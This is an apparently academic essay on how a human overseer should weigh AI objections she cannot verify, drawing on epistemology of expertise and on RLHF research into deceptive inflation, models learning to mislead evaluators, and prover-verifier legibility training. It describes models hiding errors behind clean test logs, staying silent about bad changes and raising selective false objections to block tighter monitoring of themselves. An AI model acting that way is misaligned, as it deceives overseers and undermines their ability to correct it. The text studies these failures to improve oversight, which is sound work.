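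Both questions bear on one decision, whether to approve the change or reject it. The overseer cannot approve it as reasonable while rejecting it as unsupported. If the decision depends only on reasonableness, the actual strength of the support seems irrelevant, but if it depends on that strength, she needs an answer she cannot get.

She can, however, act on an estimate of the strength. Suppose 1,000 changes have equally clean logs, and she estimates from past failures that about 30 of them contain a flaw no reviewer could have found, though she can't tell which 30. Each good change saves the company £1,000 and each bad one costs it £50,000. Approving all of them would gain £970,000 and lose £1,500,000, so she should reject them unless she can improve the odds, even though she has no objection to any particular change. Approving them all would save money only if fewer than about one change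 in 51 were bad. Here the frequency of the unreachable defeaters affects her decision, and she does not need to know what any of them is.

Both sides can use this example to support their view. The failure rate is evidence she has, so a bounded standard easily accounts for it. Advocates of ideal reasons can reply that she is estimating how often the support for a change would not survive completed reasoning, which is hard to express without the ideal standard. For software, she could count failures instead. But a weather forecast or a medical recommendation can be well supported and still turn out wrong, so counting failures works less well for them.

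The estimate also depends on somebody eventually noticing the failures. If an attacker uses the encryption flaw to read messages and leaves no trace, no record will include the attack, and the overseer's only sign of the flaw may be the model's statement that it exists.

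## What an overseer should conclude from an objection she cannot check

If the model outputs a warning that an attack on the encryption will succeed, the overseer still cannot follow the derivation or judge whether it is correct. But she now knows that the model objected, and she can treat the objection as testimony by asking how often the model objects to sound changes and how often to flawed ones.

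Before the report, the flaw counted against her approval only under the completed-reasoning standard. Now that she has some evidence of the flaw, that evidence must count under the bounded standards too.

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) describes a passer-by who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition that the listener understands but has never assessed. Whether she should accept it depends partly on whether the speaker is a mathematics professor she knows or a nine-year-old child.

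### Evidence about reasoning

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how reliable one's own or someone else's reasoning is. A model's record of past objections is higher-order evidence about the model. The objection itself can be higher-order evidence about the overseer, for instance if the objection is that she misread the test log.

In Schoenfield's version of the standard example, from *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, a cargo pilot flying from London to Philadelphia hears that her employer would now prefer the goods to go to Los Angeles. She thinks it 50% likely that she has enough fuel, but after reading her dials and reasoning about them, she becomes confident that she does. Ground control then radios that she has been suffering from hypoxia, which impairs judgement without the sufferer noticing, and that hypoxic pilots evaluate such readings no better than chance. Ground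 control is mistaken and she reasoned well, but she has every reason to trust what ground control tells her. Many epistemologists think that she should return to being 50% confident.

This verdict is hard to fit into standard Bayesian theory. An ideal Bayesian pilot would have worked out before take-off what every possible set of readings supports. Given the readings, the later state of her brain is no further evidence about how much fuel is in the tank, so her prior probabilities imply that she should ignore the message. If she lowers her confidence to 50% anyway, she abandons the policy she would have expected to be most accurate, and she expects to do better with part of her evidence than with all of it.

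Unreliable instruments cause no such trouble. If an instrument reports either P or not-P, and is right with probability r whichever is true, then a report of P should move a person's probability for P to

Pr(P) × r / [Pr(P) × r + (1 − Pr(P)) × (1 − r)]

When r is 0.5, this equals Pr(P), the probability she started with. So if someone was 80% confident that a wall is red, saw it looking red, and then learned that her colour vision does no better than chance, she should go back to 80%.

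Schoenfield argues that the obvious repair, treating the pilot's reasoning as one more instrument, fails if the instrument measures what the dial readings make it rational to believe. To end at 50% confidence, the pilot must have started out 50% confident that the readings support "enough fuel". Given the readings alone, she should then be only 50% confident that she has enough fuel, so the readings alone support neither answer. If she realises this, she cannot sensibly judge that they support one of them. The problem arises because rationality is both what the instrument measures and the rule for using it. Schoenfield sketches a way out, in which the pilot treats her reasoning as evidence of what she would think on careful reflection, so she is uncertain about her own considered opinion and not about rationality.

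The overseer can avoid most of this difficulty. The model's objection comes from another reasoner, and she can treat it as she would a thermometer reading. She can treat her own judgement the same way if she bases her confidence in a change on how often changes that passed her inspection turned out to be good, since she then makes no claim about what the log ideally supports.

She also has to be careful about what she records as evidence. Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, discuss a version of the red-light example with widgets in a factory. If an observer's evidence already includes the proposition that the widgets are red, that proposition has probability 1, and the news about the lights cannot lower it. Likewise, if an overseer records "the change is safe" as evidence once the tests have passed, a later objection cannot lower the probability that the change is safe. It can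 if she records only "the tests passed".

But the more cautious entry supports less than it seems to. Baker-Hytch and Benton show that the widgets' red appearance does not favour "they are red" over "they are not red but look red", because the second hypothesis guarantees that they look red. Likewise, a clean log cannot favour "the change is safe" over "the change is unsafe but the log is clean", so the overseer's confidence that there is no hidden flaw must rest on other evidence, such as how rare hidden flaws have been.

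In *The No Defeater Clause*, Graf (2025) makes this kind of background evidence a condition of justified belief. Theories of justification often include a clause requiring that nothing defeats the belief. Graf replaces this clause with the claim that a belief is undefeated if and only if the believer has enough higher-order evidence that the total relevant evidence supports it, and properly bases it on that higher-order evidence. The total includes evidence she has and evidence she could come to possess.

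In one of Graf's cases, Michael believes that people taste sweetness mainly with the tip of the tongue. He learned it at school, seems to remember testing it as a child, and looks it up in his old biology book. A quick web search would have shown him that it is a myth. Sarah, without checking the source, believes something she read in an unreliable tabloid, but the columnist happens to be exceptionally reliable. Graf counts Michael's belief as justified even though a defeater was available, and Sarah's as unjustified even though the columnist's reliability defeated the defeater, which was the tabloid's unreliability.

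Under Graf's clause, an overseer needs some reason beyond the absence of objections to think that changes that pass her checks are usually well supported, just as a doctor needs some evidence that he can read blood tests. If she has such a reason, an objection that never reaches her does not defeat her approval. Once the model reports the objection, she has to ask whether her higher-order evidence is still sufficient. The clause does not specify how much evidence is sufficient or how far a report should reduce it, but she can calculate the reduction if she knows how often the model objects.

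### What an objection and a silence are worth

Suppose that 90% of the outputs that pass the overseer's inspection are right. The model objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones, and she can't check any of the objections. For 1,000 outputs that pass, the numbers are as follows.

| | Right | Wrong | Probability that the output is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model objects | 180 | 80 | 0.69 |
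| Model is silent | 720 | 20 | 0.97 |
| All outputs | 900 | 100 | 0.90 |

An objection lowers the probability that an output is right from 0.9 to about 0.69, and silence raises it to about 0.97. Before the model responds, the odds that an output is right are 9 to 1. Wrong outputs are four times as likely as right ones to draw an objection, so an objection changes the odds to 9 to 4. Right outputs are four times as likely as wrong ones to draw no objection, so silence changes the odds to 36 to 1. An output is still more likely right than wrong after an objection, because only one output in ten was wrong to begin with.

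If the model objects to wrong outputs and right ones at the same rate, she learns nothing from whether it objects. If it objects to half of each, the probability stays at 0.9 whether or not it objects to this output. The probability also stays at 0.9 if the model objects to everything, however alarming its objections sound.

The model's objections can change what she should do even if nobody at the company can assess them. Approving all 1,000 changes in the earlier example, about 30 of them bad, would have lost the company £530,000. If the model objects at the rates above, it will not object to 776 good changes and 6 bad ones. If she approves only these, the company gains £776,000 from the good changes and loses £300,000 from the bad ones, for a profit of £476,000.

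### What the two rates depend on

How often the model objects to wrong outputs depends on its ability to find flaws and on whether it reports the ones it finds. It also depends on who produced the output, since a model reviewing its own work may miss a flaw for the same reason it made the mistake. How often it objects to right outputs depends on how cautious it is, how often it misreads things, and how often it stops at a misleading defeater, like the fixture that someone had deleted before the tests ran.

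How the overseer words her request probably affects both rates. If she asks for every possible concern, the model might object to 95% of wrong outputs and 70% of right ones. An objection would then lower the probability that the output is right only from 0.9 to 0.87, while silence would raise it to 0.98. If a model objects readily, its objections are weak evidence of an error, but its silence is better evidence that the output is right than silence from a model that rarely objects.

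The overseer can estimate how often the model objects to right outputs and to wrong ones without understanding any objection. For each output in a sample, she needs to know only whether the model objected and whether the output was right. She could plant bugs in 200 good code changes, give the model these along with 200 older changes that have run without trouble for years, and count the objections in each group. She could also wait and see which newly approved changes fail.

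She should track the objections she cannot check separately, because a model with a good overall record can have a poor record on these. Suppose the model raises objections she can check to 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, and objections she cannot check to another 20% of wrong outputs and 15% of right ones. The totals are still 80% and 20%, but the model's good record now comes almost entirely from objections she can check. An objection she cannot check is only a third more likely for a wrong output than for a right one, so it lowers the probability that the output is right to 0.87 instead of 0.69.

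Planted bugs have a related weakness, because people can plant only flaws they understand. A model that finds those may do much better or much worse on flaws no person could have thought of. The older changes are not a perfect comparison either, since some may contain flaws nobody has noticed.

### A novice between two experts

Before she has such a record, the overseer is in the position of Goldman's novice, who hears two supposed experts disagree and has to decide which to trust. The novice cannot use her own opinions about the subject, because she has none or does not trust them. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if she cannot assess it from her own knowledge, and exoteric if she can. Most of the steps in an expert's argument are esoteric to her.

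Goldman argues, against the philosopher John Hardwig, that a layperson's trust in an expert need not be blind. She may lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but she can have her own reasons to think that one expert's reasons are better than another's. Goldman lists five sources of such reasons: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts' expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

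An argument can help a novice even if she cannot assess it. Suppose one expert offers an apparent rebuttal to every piece of evidence a second expert presents, but the second never answers the first's evidence. The novice cannot tell whether any of the rebuttals is correct. Goldman thinks she may still take the one-sidedness of the exchange as a sign that the first expert knows more. He calls this indirect justification, because she infers how much the experts know from how they argue, and then infers who is probably right. He warns that this sign is inconclusive, and that quick and fluent replies are an even weaker sign, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too.

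The method gives some weight to an objection that the author of an output cannot answer. It gives such an objection less weight when the experts are language models, which can produce a plausible reply to almost anything in seconds. Nobody can refute an objection they cannot check, so a model that raises many of them will seem to be winning whether or not it knows more.

Consulting more experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman proves that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if he is as likely to agree with the first expert when the first is wrong as when the first is right, even if he does not always agree. Asking another copy of the same model to confirm an objection comes close to this case. If the copy repeats the objection 90% of the time whether or not the output is wrong, the probability that the output is correct stays at 0.69. If the overseer instead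 asks a different model with the same two rates as the first but independent errors, a second objection lowers that probability to 0.36.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general, and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Their dispute matters most for human experts, who may have chosen carefully whom to follow, whereas copies of one model share the same training and did not choose each other.

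### Replacing her reasons or adding to them

If the overseer comes to regard the model as an authority, she still has to decide what to do with her own reasons. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* that the fact that an authority believes something should replace a person's other reasons on the matter. This preemption principle is independent of content, so if the authority had believed something else, the person would have had reason to believe that instead. Her own conscientious judgement that she will form better beliefs by deferring, meaning beliefs that would survive her reflection on them, justifies her in doing so.

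The usual argument for preemption is that if an authority is right more often than the overseer, giving any weight to her own opinion seems to make her less accurate. Total-evidence theorists reply that she should give the authority's view great weight but still count her own reasons.

Suppose the model is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions and the overseer about 70%, their errors are independent, and each answer is equally likely in advance. When they disagree, the model is right 89% of the time. Both views tell her to side with the model. But if she ignores her own opinion, she will be 95% confident in the model's answer, when the disagreement should have lowered her confidence to 89%. Weighing the evidence doesn't reduce her accuracy if she weighs it correctly, so the case for preemption is better if she is likely to weigh it badly, for instance by trusting her own impression too much.

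Preemption has another problem when the model only raises an objection. Zagzebski's principle is about what an authority believes, and the objection "the tests would have passed even if the change were unsafe" doesn't show whether the model believes the change is unsafe. To defer, the overseer would need the model's overall verdict on the change, which may still be favourable.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Lange argues that the standard objections to preemption are more serious for AI systems than for people. An authority may have missed something the user knows, and a system's general success can lead users to assume it has considered everything. People can become stuck in a community that trusts the wrong authorities, and an automated system can shape what they see without their noticing. Christoph Jäger, who criticized Zagzebski's principle in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive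 Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), is among those who object that it cuts people off from their own grounds for belief. Lange thinks this is worse when a system gives an answer without reasons, because the user gives up her own grounds and gets none in return.

Lange therefore defends a total-evidence view. By default, the user should defer to a system that has shown itself more reliable than she is. She should withhold or reconsider deference under four conditions:

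1. The claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. She has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The encryption objection probably meets the condition about domains. A company may have tested the model on thousands of ordinary bugs, but it is unlikely to have tested it on attacks whose existence takes billions of steps to derive. The condition about independent reasons would have applied to the deleted fixture if the overseer had happened to know that a colleague removed the file on Tuesday.

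Lange also says that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt, which makes their failures hard to notice. A model that generates an unprompted objection to its own output is an exception, and the objection gives the overseer a reason to reconsider deferring to the output. But she then has to decide whether to defer to the objection, and the four conditions apply to that decision too.

The conditions determine when the overseer should stop deferring, but not how much weight she should still give the output. If she has no record for this kind of objection, she might think it is between one and four times as likely to arise when the output is wrong as when it is right. If she started with a 0.9 probability that the output was right, the objection leaves her between 0.69 and 0.9. Whether she should approve the output then depends on how bad a mistake would be.

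### Whether a model could veto any conclusion

If an overseer rejects every output that meets an objection she cannot check, the model can block any conclusion by claiming that an objection exists and that no human could follow it. The safety-case method Assurance 2.0 is open to the same abuse. Ignoring all such objections would prevent this abuse, but in the company's example it would also discard the information that made approval profitable.

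The most natural reply is that an objection is evidence against an output only if the model objects to wrong outputs more often than to right ones. A model that objected to everything would object to both at the same rate, so the overseer could disregard its objections.

The overseer may never be able to tell which objections were correct, but she can still compile the record this reply requires, because she only needs to know whether the outputs were right, and that often becomes clear later. Goldman answers a similar worry about experts by observing that a statement can be esoteric (checkable only by specialists) at one time and exoteric (checkable by novices) later. In 2000, only specialists could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. A novice can therefore learn that someone has repeatedly been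 right about things that nobody else could have known at the time.

A scoring rule makes the record more precise. Instead of asking whether the model objects, the overseer asks for the probability that the output is wrong. Under the Brier score, a rule that weather forecasters have long used, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the output was wrong and 0 if it was right. If the model's real estimate is t and it states q, its expected penalty is

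t(1 − t) + (q − t)²

The model's expected penalty is lowest when the probability it states, q, equals its real estimate, t. If it thinks an output is 5% likely to be wrong but states 80%, its expected penalty rises from about 0.05 to 0.61.

Both devices work well against a model that objects carelessly, but less well against one that objects falsely only on a few chosen occasions. One dishonest forecast among a thousand adds less than 0.001 to the average penalty. If a model already objects to 20% of right outputs, one extra false objection per hundred would raise the rate to about 21%. In a sample of 500 right outputs, chance typically moves the measured rate by nearly two percentage points, which would hide that increase. The veto worry is about a model with some aim other than a good score, since a model with only that aim would have no reason to make dishonest forecasts or extra false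 objections.

When errors are very costly, even an objector with a mediocre record can block almost any change. Given the company's costs, the overseer should approve a change only if the odds that it is good are better than 50 to 1. If she is 99% confident that a change is good, the odds are 99 to 1, and she should approve it. An objection that is twice as likely for a bad change as for a good one lowers the odds to 49.5 to 1, so she should then reject the change.

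If she rejects every change that the model objects to, she also never learns how many of them were good, so she cannot correct her estimate. She could run a random sample of them in an isolated copy of the system, though this would reveal only the kinds of failure that show up there.

The overseer can also look for patterns in what the model objects to. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can see, without knowing any oncology, that funding may have influenced the results. Similarly, if a model objected to 20% of sound changes in general but to 60% of sound changes that tightened monitoring of the model itself, the overseer would have a reason to discount its objections to changes of that kind.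 Looking for patterns would not help her detect a single false objection about something important.

A model that chooses when to object can also stay silent about one bad change. In the company's example, that silence costs fifty times as much as a false objection to a good change. The company approves changes only because the model stays silent, so it would have rejected the bad change if it had never asked the model.

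## What training rewards when only visible defeaters count

A model can learn to stay silent about bad changes without ever planning to, because its training may have rewarded silence.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several outputs for a task, and the overseer marks each one down for the defeaters she sees. She cannot mark millions of outputs, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict her marks. An algorithm then adjusts the first model to make outputs with high predicted marks more likely, and the process repeats. A defeater she never sees has no effect on any of these steps.

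Suppose 60% of the software changes a model writes are sound and 40% have a flaw that makes a test fail. The overseer gives 10 points for a clean test log and 4 points for a visible failure. These points match what the changes are worth to the company, since a visible flaw only takes time to fix. A change with a flaw that nobody sees reaches customers and is worth −30. The model can leave the errors visible, or it can add code that catches them and keeps the log clean. If it adds the code and says so in a note, the overseer gives the change 4 points and has someone redo the work.

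| What the model does | Average mark | Average value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves errors visible | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Hides errors and says so | 4 | 4 |
| Hides errors and says nothing | 10 | −6 |

A sound change and a change with a hidden flaw both get 10 points, so the flawed one has no direct advantage. Hiding errors scores higher on average because the model can do it every time, while it writes a sound change only 60% of the time. If 95% of its changes were sound, leaving errors visible would average 9.7 points, and hiding them would add much less.

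Training also discourages the note, because the note lowers the model's score by six points. If an overseer uses the model's objections as evidence but marks an output down whenever the model objects to it, training makes the model object less often to wrong outputs, and she can infer less from its silence. She would do better to score the objections separately for accuracy and leave them out of the output's mark.

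### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. In their setting, the model sees everything that happens in an episode, s, but the evaluator sees only an observation of it, o(s). The episode's true value to her is G(s). Since she doesn't know exactly what happened, she has a belief B, which gives a probability to each episode that might lie behind the observation. The value she expects is

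G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible episodes s′. Lang and colleagues show that if an episode always produces the same observation, standard training with unlimited feedback learns G_obs instead of G, up to a constant. It therefore selects the policy, or rule for choosing actions, whose episodes look best to the evaluator on average. The same problem affects direct preference optimisation, a common method that does without a separate reward model.

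The evaluator can err in either direction. Her overestimation error for an episode is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and her underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Either error is zero when the difference runs the other way. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the averages of these errors under a policy. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained policy with the policy that is truly best:

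- Deceptive inflation occurs if the trained policy has a higher E⁺ and also looks better to the evaluator.
- Overjustification occurs if the trained policy has a lower E⁻ but is actually worse.

They prove that if the two policies really differ, so that the trained one is not truly best and the best one does not look best, at least one of these failures must occur. The argument is short. For any policy,

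average G_obs = average G + E⁺ − E⁻

The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either E⁺ has risen or E⁻ has fallen. A rise in E⁺ is deceptive inflation, because the policy also looks better, and a fall in E⁻ is overjustification, because the policy is also worse. In the table, silently hiding errors raises E⁺ from 0 to 16 because the overseer overvalues 40% of the changes by 40 points each.

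In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrates both failures with a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. The child commits deceptive inflation if he sweeps the dirt under the couch, and overjustification if he carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, see him working.

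Which failure occurs depends on how suspicious the overseer is. If she believes that a fraction q of clean logs hide a flaw, a clean log is worth 10 − 40q points to her. When q is above 0.15, she gives it fewer points than a visible failure, and the model no longer gains by hiding errors. But her suspicion also lowers the scores of sound changes. When q is 0.2, a sound change gets only 2 points, and the model could gain by attaching a forty-page trace to prove that nothing is hidden. If having to read the trace lowers the change's real value to her from 10 points to 7, the change still gets 7 points instead of 2. In simulations by Lang and colleagues, an agent that installs software learns to suppress error messages if the overseer trusts an empty log too much, and to print long logs she doesn't want if she trusts it too little.

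How suspicious an evaluator should be of a clean log also changes during training. At first no clean log has a hidden flaw behind it, but once the model has learned to hide errors, 40% of clean logs do. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between G_obs and G would disappear if the evaluator knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, but they call this case unrealistic.

In the interview, Filan points out that their definition makes deception depend on the evaluator's actual beliefs, however poor they are. If a robot opens the refrigerator and its owner concludes that it has cleaned the whole house, her mistake adds to E⁺. Emmons replies that the definition leaves out what goes on inside the agent by design. He thinks it best fits behaviour that training has selected because it produces false beliefs, and training would not select opening a refrigerator unless this won approval. Filan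 also suggests that someone who is worried about what the AI is doing and wants to design a better one may welcome overjustification. But if that information is worth what she gives up for it, her true values should include it, and the extra explanation would then not count as a loss.

### Crediting feedback to what the overseer believed

If the overseer mistakes one episode for another, a developer could keep her feedback and apply it to the episode she thought she saw. Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, using a 2017 example in which evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. The evaluators' approval taught the system to put its hand there instead of grasping the ball. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed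 could have treated their approval as approval of grasping.

Lang and Forré describe an episode by its features. Let λ be how strongly each feature is present, ε how strongly the overseer believes it is present, and R how much she values it. Then

true value = Σ λ × R

feedback = Σ ε × R

where both sums run over the features. A developer who knows ε and the feedback can try to solve for R, then combine R with λ to find the true value.

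In the software example, the features might be "the change is sound" and "the log hides a flaw". The overseer sees a clean log, believes only the first feature is present and gives 10 points, so she values soundness at 10. The developer can't tell from this score how she values a hidden flaw, because she didn't believe there was one. If she gives −30 points in another case where she believes the log hides a flaw, the developer can work out both values. If the first change did contain a hidden flaw, it now gets −30 instead of 10. Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the true value of every episode if the overseer's beliefs, across everything she might observe, linearly cover the feature combinations that can occur.

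The method assumes that the developer knows the relevant features, what the overseer believes on seeing each observation, and which features are really present. It also assumes that the features' values can be added together. When a defeater is uncheckable, the hardest requirement to meet is knowing which features are really present. To correct the mark in the example, someone or something has to establish that this log hides a flaw. The method could therefore help an overseer who misses something the developer can see, but it provides no independent information about an attack on encryption that no human can follow.

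Lang and Forré try to relax the need for exact knowledge by showing that a less exact belief model can replace the true one under two conditions. The replacement must be able to represent all the values and feedback that the true model allows, and feedback must still determine every episode's value under it. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI system, from which a linear map might recover the features people care about. The proposal is preliminary, and it would make the correction depend on how accurately the system represents what happened.

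The earlier paper by Lang and colleagues includes a small test with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs were given to the algorithm. Standard training found the best policy in none of the four cases, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In the remaining case, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages. The feedback could therefore show only an average value for the two outcomes, not how much the evaluator disliked the suppression. Their theory predicted the same ambiguity in one of the three successful cases, and they attribute that success to luck.

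### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Researchers have also looked for this effect in real people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the question task, they tried two reward models, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

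Wen and colleagues then sampled 250 questions for each task and had people judge the models' outputs from before and after training. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
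|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. Programs written after training also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made their logic harder to follow. Evaluators spent an average of 558 seconds on a program from the trained model and 540 on one from the original, so they were not trying less hard.

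The question-answering results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the training passages so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but had no way to determine whether the answer was right.

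Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text cannot fully explain it. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models in the other two settings. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but in a longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this and similar issues explained most of the effect on programs.

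In a reply included in the longer version, the original team says that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long articles. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper never mentioned this choice, and that the human judges in the earlier work it followed had other help judging whether an argument was correct.

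A reward model without access to the passage is an extreme case of an overseer who cannot see the defeaters. The question experiments suggest what happens when an overseer can see almost none of them, but they are poor evidence about ordinary training. In the corrected run, the model could score well by being right, much as a programmer whose changes are sound 95% of the time has little reason to hide errors. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' reactions.

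### Training solutions that a weaker model can check

Rewarding a model only for correct outputs removes its incentive to hide flaws, but it may leave the overseer unable to tell that the outputs are correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found this with school-level maths problems with known answers. When they trained a model only to get the answers right, its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

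Kirchner and colleagues then trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from provers of earlier rounds. The prover then learned to write solutions that this verifier would accept, correct ones in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role.

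In the version that worked best, if the verifier scored a solution above average for that problem, the reward was the amount above average when the solution suited the prover's role and minus that amount when it did not. Every other solution got −1. The helpful prover was therefore penalized more for a convincing wrong answer the more convincing it was, which is the opposite of what happened when the model hid errors from the overseer.

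Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people became better and faster at judging its solutions. By the end, people found its solutions about as easy to check as those of the original model, which was much less accurate. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap known as the "legibility tax". The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler and people caught fewer of them, although this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws.

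The method also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to check. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but people found them hard to check, perhaps because the sneaky prover could more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poorly chosen training settings might also explain the failures at both extremes.

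The known answers stop the helpful prover from being rewarded for hidden mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues left training without known answers for later work. If the overseer's opinion were the only label, a wrong solution that fooled her would count as correct, and the helpful prover would get a high reward for it.

They suggest that a model might avoid the legibility tax by reasoning in whatever way works best and then writing a separate, readable proof for the checker. This would help a reader check the proof, but a reader deciding whether to trust a less formal argument may also need the doubts that came up in the reasoning.

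### What the version people read may leave out

Many current models reason before writing an answer for the user. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (September 2026), Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert compared how well the reasoning and the answer withstand questioning. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer, and separated the reasoning before each verdict from the justification presented to the reader.

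A judge model identified the type of argument in each text, such as an argument from consequences, and adapted a standard list of critical questions to the dilemma. These questions cover the conditions that would defeat that type of argument. The original model answered them, and two judge models scored its defence on whether the claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. The judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed at least one criterion, and a person settled the disagreements.

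The models defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference for individual answers averaged 0.035 for acceptability, 0.027 for grounds, and close to zero for relevance, where nearly every defence scored well. All eight models with readable reasoning showed this advantage, while the ninth, GPT-5.4, has encrypted reasoning. The type of argument also changed between reasoning and justification in 20–42% of dilemmas, depending on the model, and arguments from consequences were about twice as common in the justifications as in the reasoning.

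Henselmans and colleagues suggest that the style models use with readers typically discourages them from listing failure modes and trade-offs, which they do more freely in their reasoning. If so, people read a version that leaves out some defeaters the model had already considered, much as we would expect from training on the overseer's marks. But the study did not count omitted objections or vary how the models were trained, so it does not test this explanation. A model defending its justification also saw only the justification, while one defending its reasoning saw both, and Henselmans and colleagues have not ruled out that this extra information caused the difference. For two of the models, they had only the provider's summary of the reasoning, which may not be faithful to the original.

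Their scoring method could create the same problem if developers used it for training. Defences that scored poorly on grounds contained more words like "might" and "perhaps", and most had qualified a claim under questioning rather than contradicted it. The scores do not distinguish evading a question from conceding a sound objection, so a model trained to raise them could learn to stop making such concessions, just as the model in the software example would learn to stop writing the note.

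## Accepting a claim through checks that a person or a proof checker can carry out

An overseer who scores outputs by how good they look to her can be misled by an output that only looks good. She is better protected if she accepts a claim only after it passes checks that a false claim would probably fail. These checks can give her good reason to believe the claim even if she cannot follow the model's full argument.

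Suppose a model multiplies two large tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, and claims that the product is C. The overseer can check this with a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977, which is much quicker than redoing the multiplication. The overseer draws a random list of zeros and ones, t, multiplies B by t and then A by the result, and compares the answer with C times t. If C is right, the two answers always match. If some entry of C is wrong, changing the number in t that multiplies that entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two answers, so they cannot match in both cases. A wrong C therefore fails at least half the time, and it passes five independent tests at most once in 32.

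These odds don't depend on how the model arrived at C or what kind of mistake it made. A wrong C would fail the tests just as often even if the model raised an objection to one step of its calculation that the overseer could not follow. Only an objection to the tests themselves, such as that the model could predict t, would make the tests less reliable.

### Checking 59 steps out of 10,000

Freivalds' test resembles an interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues formalised in the 1980s. A powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, often chosen at random, and checks the answers. The procedure is sound if it rarely accepts false claims, whatever the prover does, and complete if it usually accepts true ones. In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that always carries out its steps correctly.

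Human verifiers do make slips. Suppose a model's argument has 10,000 steps and the overseer has time to check only some of them. If 5% of the steps are flawed, a randomly chosen step is sound 95% of the time, and the probability that 59 such steps are all sound is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

So if she checks 59 steps and rejects the argument when she finds any flaw, she will accept an argument this bad less than 5% of the time. Checking 59 steps would also be enough for an argument of ten million steps.

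But if she wrongly fails 1% of sound steps, she would reject a fully sound argument about 45% of the time, because it passes all 59 checks with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or about 0.55. If she allowed one failed check, she would need 93 checks for the same protection and would still reject about 24% of fully sound arguments. Rereading the steps she fails would help if she had been careless, but probably not if she had misunderstood them.

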